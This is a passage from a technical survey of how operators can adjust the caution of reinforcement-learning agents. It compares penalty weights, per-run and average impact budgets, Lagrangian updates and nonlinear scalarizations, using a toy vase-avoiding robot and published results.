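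On a simulated two-legged walker, the policies fell into four families, each covering its own stretch of the Pareto front. Policies from different families could have different gaits. Within a family, averaging the parameters of neighboring policies gave the desired trade-off with errors below 1 percent on most tasks. Averaging policies from different families didn't work, so an operator moving from one family to another needs what the researchers call a "hard switch".

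They concluded that no single continuous family can represent the best policies well, and extended the criticism to networks that take the weights as an input, though they didn't test such a network. Their experiment compared their method with a general policy that adapts to each weight through a little extra training. On the walker, that policy reached a hypervolume of 2.10 million, against 4.82 million for the separate families.

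Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, ran a more direct test with one hypernetwork that outputs all the parameters of a policy. It had a larger average hypervolume than the separate families on five of seven robot tasks. On the walker, it reached 5.37 million, compared with 4.41 million for the separate families, and its policies formed a single curve in parameter space, whereas the earlier study had found four groups.

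Some of the gaps between families may be artifacts of training. Xu and colleagues started from several unrelated random networks, and policies trained from different starting networks can have very different parameters even when they behave alike. Shu and colleagues first trained one policy with equal weights and developed all the others from it. Neither study isolated the effect of the starting point. The different gaits suggest that at least some of the families were not just artifacts. The single curve shows parameters, not movements, so we can't tell from it whether the walker changes its gait gradually.

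The continuous family of policies also contained a jump. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, two similar settings of the weights produced clearly different policies, and many settings led to nearly the same corner of the Pareto front. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the weighted sum, which can't pick out solutions on flat or inward-curving parts of the front. The hypernetwork's output is continuous, but it can change so steeply that the operator sees a jump.

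Two features of the evaluation make such transitions easy to overlook. The hypernetwork's hypervolume on HalfCheetah was only 4 percent below that of the separate families. The researchers also ran the policy at 2,000 settings but plotted only the outcomes that no other outcome beat. If the network blended two gaits badly at some settings in between, those settings would be missing from the plots.

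### Tests for a hidden jump

The test that takes the least effort is to check the network's outputs without running the agent. The operator saves a set of states from a simulator or earlier runs, gives the network each state with thousands of values of λ, and records its outputs. For the robot with the vase, the outputs would show the steering passing through 0. For a greedy agent, they would show a switch from one action to another, and for one that samples its actions, a steady shift in the probabilities. The outputs don't show whether an action in between is harmful, so the operator still has to run the agent at weights where the outputs change quickly.

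Plotting individual runs helps because each kind of transition leaves different traces in the results. The table describes them for the examples above.

| What the operator plots | Continuous steering | Greedy choice, exact estimates | Random choice, temperature 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Dips from about 5 to 2 | Has a kink | At most 0.11 below the best |
| Average impact | Rises to 5 between 2 and 1 | Drops from 5 to 1 | Slides from 5 to 1 |
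| Individual runs near λ = 1 | All hit the vase | All follow the same plan at a given weight | Some have an impact of 1 and others 5 |

When the agent chooses randomly between the two plans, its average score and average impact both look harmless, and the two plans are visible only in individual runs. Twenty runs at λ = 1.22 would usually include a broken vase, but at λ = 1.5 the agent breaks the vase in only 0.7 percent of runs, so twenty runs would probably not include one.

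The operator should also test the weight halfway between any two neighboring weights whose impacts differ, then repeat this on whichever half still contains the difference. As the interval narrows, the difference shrinks if behavior changes gradually but stays the same size if behavior jumps.

Bisecting can also find damage that lies between two safe settings. Suppose the operator has run the steering robot at λ = 0.5 and λ = 3 and recorded impacts of 2 and 1. Further tests at 1.75, 1.125, 0.813, 0.969 and 1.047 each give an impact of 1 or 2. In the sixth test, at 1.008, the robot hits the vase. The initial difference of 1 in impact might have seemed too small to pursue. The search belongs in a simulator because it finds damaging settings by causing the damage.

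A fixed grid of weights is a poor substitute, because a breakpoint or a bad blend can fall between any two neighboring points.

Once the operator has narrowed down where a transition occurs, they can check whether it comes from the task itself by training specialists on both sides of it. For the vase agent, that could mean training several agents at λ = 0.9 and several at λ = 1.1. If agents trained at the same weight follow the same plan, but the plan differs between the two weights, there is probably a true breakpoint between them. A conditioned network that changes gradually over that range is either blending the two plans or choosing between them at random.

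The operator can also compare the network's score with the specialists' scores, which can be calculated at any weight without running the specialists again. At λ = 1, the specialists for passing left and passing right both score 5, and the conditioned robot that hits the vase scores 2. Scoring below both specialists is strong evidence of a bad blend. An agent that chose between the two specialists' plans at random would still score 5 and pass this test, so the operator also needs to check the individual runs.

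Training separate specialists from scratch, each at one fixed penalty weight, takes a lot of compute. It takes less to copy the conditioned network and train the copy further at one fixed weight. If the score rises noticeably, the conditioned network was suboptimal at that weight. If it doesn't, the conditioned network could still be suboptimal, because the copy may have kept the original's behavior, as it would if neither had ever found the detour.

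Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, propose a measure that needs no specialists. Their benchmark is a simulated city where an agent divides resources among competing demands, and designers can shape the objectives to break the Pareto front into separate pieces. Besides hypervolume, they calculate the share of the agent's outcomes that no other outcome of the same agent beats. The steering robot's collision would lower this share, because passing on the right earns the same return with less impact. But they run each policy without randomness, so the measure wouldn't show that a policy chooses between two plans by chance.

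### Breakpoints that these tests miss

All of these tests depend on which states the operator examines. If the agent enters a storeroom with a vase in one run out of 200, twenty runs at a given weight have a 90 percent chance of never reaching it. The average impact would barely change at the storeroom's breakpoint, so the operator would have no reason to bisect there. The operator would need about 600 runs at a single weight to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the room at least once.

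Zou and colleagues ran into this problem in their own evaluation. One of their continuous policies appeared to satisfy the safety constraints when the car started at random positions. It failed only when the car started within about a centimeter of the center line, which they suggest is why earlier studies missed the problem. They found the failures by deliberately starting the car there. With an adjustable penalty weight, a failure may require both a rare state and a narrow range of λ, which makes a random test even less likely to find it.

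Designers can look for such states by starting the simulator with the agent already beside a vase, at a fork or halfway through a bold plan, and repeating the tests from there. The critic's separate forecasts of reward and impact can suggest where to look. If two actions have nearly equal scores but very different forecasts of impact, a small change in λ could change which one the agent chooses. This search is only as reliable as the forecasts, and it covers only the states that somebody thought to include.

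Breakpoints also move when the agent's surroundings change. An operator who finds the jump at λ = 1 in one house might set the weight to 1.1 and watch the agent go round every vase. In another house, the detour may take longer and earn only 5. The breakpoint there is (10 − 5)/(5 − 1) = 1.25, so the same agent, still at 1.1, goes through the vase, which is the best policy at that weight.

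## Budgets and other objectives that reach intermediate caution

Instead of a penalty weight, the operator can give the agent an impact budget b, and the agent looks for the highest task return R it can get while keeping impact C within b. The operator then doesn't have to track breakpoints that move from one house to another. With a budget of 1, the vase agent takes the detour whether it earns 6 or 5.

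Operators may also find it easier to decide how much damage they can accept than how much task return a unit of damage is worth. Rescaling the task reward changes the meaning of the penalty weight λ but not of the budget b. The right budget still depends on the units of impact and the size of the job, since an agent that tidies ten rooms needs a larger budget than one that tidies one.

### A limit on the average and a limit on every run

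A budget can limit the average impact over many runs or the impact of each run, and the two kinds favor different plans. The vase agent can stay put (a return of 0 and an impact of 0), go round (6 and 1), squeeze past (7.5 and 3) or go through (10 and 5).

| Budget | Best behavior if the average must fit | Average return | Best behavior if every run must fit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays put or goes round, with equal odds | 3 | Stays put | 0 |
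| 1 | Goes round | 6 | Goes round | 6 |
| 2 | Goes round in 75% of runs, through in 25% | 7 | Goes round | 6 |
| 3 | Goes round in 50% of runs, through in 50% | 8 | Squeezes past | 7.5 |
| 4 | Goes round in 25% of runs, through in 75% | 9 | Squeezes past | 7.5 |
| 5 | Goes through | 10 | Goes through | 10 |

With a budget of 3 that limits only average damage, the agent breaks the vase in half of its runs. If the same budget limits every run, the agent squeezes past instead, which it doesn't do under any penalty weight. Its behavior still changes abruptly when the per-run budget reaches 1, 3 and 5, but it never does more damage than the operator has allowed.

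Training an agent for one budget usually still uses a penalty weight. The training program maximizes R − λ(C − b), raising λ when impact exceeds b and lowering it when impact is below b. Here λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. An agent trained this way fits only the budget used in training, so an adjustable agent needs the budget as an input.

### Training at three budgets and testing at thirteen

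Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind, known as CCPO, whose input is a limit on average cost. Training has two parts:

1. Several agents collect data, each under its own budget. A critic learns to predict reward and cost from this data. Each prediction is the product of two sets of numbers, one that depends only on the state and action and one that depends only on the budget.
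2. For any budget b, including those with no data, the program uses the critic to calculate how likely each action should be. It then trains the policy network to reproduce those probabilities.

In the second part, the target probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s,b)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a,b) - \lambda_b\,Q_C(s,a,b)}{\eta_b}\right)$$

Here π_old is the current policy, and η_b limits how far the new one can move from it. The program finds λ_b and η_b by solving a small optimization problem for each budget. CCPO therefore still uses a penalty weight internally, but the operator doesn't have to choose it.

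Yao and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far average cost can exceed an untried budget. It rests on two assumptions about the best policy. The first is that its predicted rewards and costs really do split into the two sets of numbers. The second is that the numbers that depend on the budget follow a polynomial of degree p, apart from random errors with a normal distribution. If the data come from N evenly spaced budgets, then with a chosen level of confidence

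$$C_b - b \le \frac{z\,B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\,\sigma K\sqrt{M}$$

where C_b is the average cost at budget b. The confidence level sets z, the largest spread of the random errors is σ, K limits the size of the state-action numbers, and M is how many of them there are. B and β depend only on p. Adding more training budgets lowers the limit, and it does so faster when the model can represent a polynomial of higher degree.

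The second assumption is doubtful near a breakpoint. Under a limit on the average, the vase agent's best return rises by 6 for each unit of budget up to 1, and by 1 for each unit after that. A polynomial can't follow this corner exactly, and its errors there would be systematic, not random. An operator also can't calculate the limit in practice, because measuring σ would require knowing the best policy at many budgets.

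In the experiments, simulated robots ran between two boundaries or circled inside a safe region, and incurred costs for crossing a boundary or speeding. The data came from budgets of 20, 40 and 60. Yao and colleagues tested the agent at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. Ten of these had no data, and four of those ten were outside the range from 20 to 60. The table gives the average cost above budget at the ten budgets without data, counting runs within budget as zero. "Budget as extra input" adds the budget to the state of an ordinary safe-learning agent. The blended policies combine the outputs of the two separately trained policies with the nearest budgets.

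| Task | CCPO | Budget as extra input (SAC) | Blended policies (PPO) | Blended policies (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Four-legged "ant," running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

CCPO had the lowest overspend on three of the five tasks. One set of blended policies overspent less than CCPO on the circling drone, but earned only a little over half as much reward. Another overspent less on the ant and earned 8 percent less reward. Training the blended TRPO policies at six budgets instead of three cut their average overspend on the first four tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO averaged 0.7 with three budgets.

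Both parts of CCPO's training helped reduce overspend. On the circling drone, removing the split critic raised overspend at the ten budgets from 0.47 to 7.74, and removing the other part raised it to 2.73.

These results are encouraging for budgets between those used to collect data, but the averages don't show how many runs exceeded their budget or by how much the worst one did. The costs also build up in small amounts as a robot strays out of bounds, so the agent can use nearly all of its budget without exceeding it, whereas breaking a vase instead of going round it uses 4 more units all at once.

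### A budget that runs down

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns only from recordings. The agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its inputs are its recent states and actions, the reward it should still earn and the cost it may still incur. After every step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received from the remaining amounts. If the vase agent had a budget of 3 and nudged a chair, it would continue with a budget of 2. A fixed λ gives the agent no such record of the damage it has already done.

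An operator could ask for more reward than the budget allows. To handle such requests, Liu and colleagues add artificial examples to the data. Each one pairs an impossible request with the best recorded run that stays within the budget, so the agent learns to miss the reward target rather than exceed the budget.

This training mattered more than giving the model the budget as an input. An ordinary transformer that received the budget but was trained without any of the new methods used 4.4 times its budget on average over five tasks. The full version used 72 percent of its budget, and without the artificial examples it used 154 percent.

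Liu and colleagues also tested budgets higher than any cost in the training recordings. The agent's actual cost leveled off, as if it had received the largest budget from training. A simpler network that imitated recordings with the requested cost did worse, as its cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on others.

Leveling off is a safe failure when a budget is too large, because the agent leaves some of it unused, but it would be unsafe for a budget smaller than any in the data. If the agent treated a budget of 0.5 as if it were 3, it would scrape the wall even though the operator's budget was too small to allow nudging a chair.

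Budgets are also more sensitive than weights to a constant error in predicted cost. Liu and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every predicted return doesn't change which plan is best, but adding a constant to every predicted cost can change which plans fit the limit. Suppose the vase agent underestimates the impact of every plan by 2. With a limit of 3 on every run, going through appears to fit the limit, so the agent breaks the vase. With a penalty weight, all four scores rise by 2λ and the choice stays the same.

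### Letting the weight follow the budget

An operator who already has a weight-conditioned policy can turn it into a budgeted one by adjusting the weight while the agent runs. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that takes the state and the Lagrange multipliers as inputs, with the multipliers sampled from a range. For an impact budget there is one multiplier, λ, and training is the same as for any weight-conditioned policy. After training, the program updates λ at the end of each period k:

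$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\bar{C}_k - b)\right)$$

where C̄_k is the average impact during that period and η sets the step size. The weight rises after the agent exceeds the budget and falls after it uses less.

Suppose the vase agent has a budget of 3, η is 0.15, each period is one run and λ starts at 0, as it does in their algorithm. The agent breaks the vase in the first four runs, with λ at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. When λ reaches 1.2, the agent goes around the vase, which lowers λ to 0.9, and then it alternates between the two plans. Its average impact approaches 3 and its average return approaches 8.

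Starting from a higher weight delays the damage. If the weight started at 6.3, the agent would stay put once and go round 17 times before breaking its first vase.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the limits with probability one in the long run, and that the expected return falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2. B is the largest difference between a constrained quantity and its limit in one step. If each run of the vase agent counts as one step, B is 3 and the shortfall is at most about 0.68. The proof makes three assumptions:

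- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- The constrained quantities have a maximum size.
- The average measured in each period is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average.

They also assume that the policy is optimal for each multiplier, but a trained network is only approximately optimal. If no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps rising and eventually leaves the range sampled during training.

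The updates must continue for as long as the agent runs. If the operator froze λ at 0.9, the agent would break every vase, and at 1.2 it would never use the extra allowance. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show why, using an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. Choosing randomly between the available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weights ensure that the agent learns to do this. When the multipliers can change, the weight on visiting a neglected region rises until the agent goes there.

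"With probability one" refers to the average over an endless run, so it doesn't protect any particular vase. *Saute RL* (2022), a paper on meeting limits in almost every run instead of on average, also questions whether the training procedure of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues produces a policy that meets the limits with probability one.

### Adjustable preferences under a fixed limit

Designers can also fix the limit on harm and leave other trade-offs adjustable. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that takes preferences between objectives, such as speed and energy use, as inputs, while the limits on cost stay the same. Each training update makes the smallest change to the policy that improves every objective in proportion to its preference and keeps costs within their limits. If the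 policy already exceeds a limit, the update ignores the objectives and only reduces the cost.

Kim and colleagues report that their method met the limits on every task. They prove that, in finite problems, a slightly modified version reaches a policy that no other permitted policy beats. The proof doesn't establish which such policy the agent reaches for a given preference, so it doesn't guarantee that changing the preference will have the effect an operator expects. Applied to an impact penalty, the method would let a user trade speed against energy but not raise the limit on damage.

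Changing the preference weights during a run can undermine such a limit. *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* (Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a guarantee for a fixed set of weights covers only the states the agent visits under those weights, which may not include the state where the weights change.

They therefore train a second policy to choose the weights every five steps, with a limit of two collisions per episode. In a simulated corridor with slowly moving obstacles, this policy put more weight on avoiding collisions near an obstacle and reduced that weight afterwards. Average collisions settled below two once training enforced the limit, and the agent reached fewer goals. The limit applied to a smoothed average, so single episodes could still exceed it. The results come from three training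 runs.

### A score that moves gradually between plans

An operator can keep a weight as the input and replace the weighted sum with another formula. Kubo and colleagues use smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value and concentrates on the larger weighted shortfall. For return and impact, with w as the weight on impact, the agent maximizes

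$$u = -\tau \log\left[\exp\left(\frac{(1-w)(R^* - R)}{\tau}\right) + \exp\left(\frac{w\,(C - C^*)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

R* is at least as high as any return the agent can achieve, and C* is at least as low as any impact. The parameter τ controls the smoothing. When τ is close to zero, u is approximately the negative of the larger weighted shortfall, so the best policy usually balances the two shortfalls.

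The table compares this score with the weighted sum for the vase agent, which may choose between plans at random. It assumes that R* is 10, C* is 0 and τ is very small.

| w | Equivalent λ in the weighted sum | Impact with the weighted sum | Average impact with Tchebycheff | Average return with Tchebycheff | Runs that break the vase with Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 75% |
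| 0.4 | 0.67 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 | 0% |

The averages no longer jump. But at w = 0.6 the agent breaks the vase in a quarter of its runs, whereas with the weighted sum it always goes around the vase.

Kubo and colleagues prove that each setting of the weights has exactly one best combination of average returns. Maximizing u means minimizing the sum of the exponentials inside the brackets. Each exponential curves upward in its own objective, so the sum is strictly convex. Because the agent may randomize, the achievable averages include every point between any two achievable points. Two points therefore can't tie for the minimum, because the point halfway between them would have a smaller sum. Maximizing a weighted sum of the average returns does allow such ties, as at λ = 1.

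They also prove that the best averages are Lipschitz continuous in the weights, provided that every weight is at least some δ above zero. This means there is a fixed number L such that the averages never change by more than L times the change in the weights. The proof compares two quantities:

- μ is a minimum for how sharply the sum of exponentials curves around its lowest point.
- U is a maximum for how much the slope of that sum changes per unit of change in the weights.

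If the weights move by a distance d, the slope at the old minimum changes by at most Ud. Since the slope grows by at least μ per unit of distance from the minimum, the new minimum is at most Ud/μ from the old one, so L = U/μ.

L can be far too large to help an operator. For the vase agent with R* = 11, C* = −1, τ = 1 and δ = 0.1, L is about 65 million, but near w = 0.4 the averages change by only about 11 times the change in the weights. L also grows without bound as τ or δ approaches zero.

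The proofs cover finite problems with exact solutions, and Kubo and colleagues have no corresponding theory for neural networks. The resulting set of average returns is unique, but several different policies may achieve it.

The setting also depends on the ideal values, which a deep network's training program has to estimate. If it overestimated R* as 12, the vase agent at w = 0.4 would break the vase in 80 percent of runs instead of 50. Small changes in the task matter less. In the house where the detour earns only 5, average impact at w = 0.8 rises from 1 to about 1.2, while a similar change under the weighted sum can raise impact from 1 to 5.

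To find the best policy, the algorithm measures the current average returns, calculates how much a small improvement in each would raise u, and uses those amounts as temporary coefficients in a weighted sum of the returns. It then improves the policy for that sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, and repeats. In the exact version for finite problems, if the initial policy varies continuously with the weights, so does the policy after any finite number of rounds. Kubo and colleagues leave open whether this remains true as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

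CAPQL, an earlier algorithm by Lu, Herman and Yu, also reaches outcomes between the corners of the Pareto front. It keeps the weighted sum and adds entropy regularization, a bonus for randomness. The bonus remains at the end of training, so CAPQL maximizes a different objective from the one the operator stated. Kubo and colleagues' method penalizes each policy only for differing from the previous one, so the penalty fades as the policy settles. In a test problem with four states and two actions, the weighted sum found only corners, CAPQL found biased outcomes in between, and the new method covered the front more evenly.

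On eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, the deep version ranked first of six methods by hypervolume, with an average rank of 1.75 against 4.12 for CAPQL and 4.25 for the weighted sum. Its lead in expected utility was small and within the margin of error, with an average rank of 3.12 against 3.50 and 3.88. Hypervolume and expected utility do not measure controllability.

### Nonlinear objectives for low-impact agents

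Researchers on side effects have also proposed thresholds and nonlinear scores. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that derives its impact penalty from changes in the observed state of the environment. The agent weighs impact against the task using several rules based on lexicographic ordering, which ranks one objective ahead of another instead of adding them up.

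Such a rule can work like a budget if it has a threshold. If the vase agent treats every plan with an impact of 3 or less as equally safe and then chooses the one with the highest return, it squeezes past.

Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy value estimates cause problems for rules of this kind. Suppose the agent's estimate for squeezing past varies between 2.95 and 3.05. The agent accepts the plan at 2.95, but at 3.05 it rejects the plan and goes round. With a weighted sum, an error of 0.05 changes the choice only if two plans already have nearly equal scores.

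In an Alignment Forum post, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favor a continuous trade-off over a threshold. Their score gives diminishing credit for larger gains and penalties that grow exponentially with losses. On BreakableBottles, a common toy problem for low-impact agents, an agent with this kind of score learned faster than one that first satisfied a safety threshold and then pursued its task.

A simpler curved penalty shows how such a score can select an intermediate plan. If the vase agent maximizes R − λC², with the square applied to each run's total impact, squeezing past is the best plan for λ between about 0.156 and 0.188. Mixing the other plans at random doesn't score higher, because each run that breaks the vase incurs the full penalty of 25λ. The range is narrow, though, and the agent has to track its impact so far, because each further unit adds a larger penalty than the last.

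According to a reply under the post, applying the curve to each step's reward makes an agent more averse to risk than applying it to predicted totals, because good steps can't offset a bad one. But it also makes the agent learn more slowly.

Smith and colleagues note that objectives need comparable scales and that a very conservative agent may never act, problems that also arise with penalty weights. They suggest that such inaction could be a good time to ask a person for guidance. Another commenter valued separate objectives partly because a person could change how the agent combines them while it runs.

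### What each input specifies

| Input | What the operator specifies | What remains uncertain at an untried value |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | How much task return a unit of impact is worth | How much impact the agent will have |
| Budget for the average | The highest acceptable average impact | How often single runs exceed it, and whether the network keeps to it |
| Budget for every run | The highest acceptable impact in any run | Whether rare runs exceed it, and whether any useful plan fits |
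| Budget with an updated multiplier | The long-run average impact and how fast the weight responds | How much damage comes before the weight has adjusted |
| Smooth Tchebycheff weights | The balance between shortfalls from ideal return and ideal impact | What single runs look like, and how errors in the ideal values shift the balance |
| Threshold with lexicographic ordering | The impact below which only task return matters | Which plan the agent picks when estimates are close to the threshold |

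Even when a policy takes a budget or another objective as input instead of a penalty weight, it's still necessary to know which values training covered. CCPO can train its policy on a budget that supplied no data, but this relies on its critic generalizing to that budget. The transformer had no recordings above its highest budgets. It behaved safely there in experiments on a few robot tasks, but this isn't guaranteed.

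A budget makes one kind of failure easier to recognize. If an operator tries a budget of 3 and measures an impact of 5 in a run that had to stay within it, the agent has failed. At an untried λ of 0.9, the best policy might also produce an impact of 5, so the operator can't tell from the impact alone whether the network is at fault. Staying within the budget doesn't show that the agent works well, since an agent that stands still will meet every budget.
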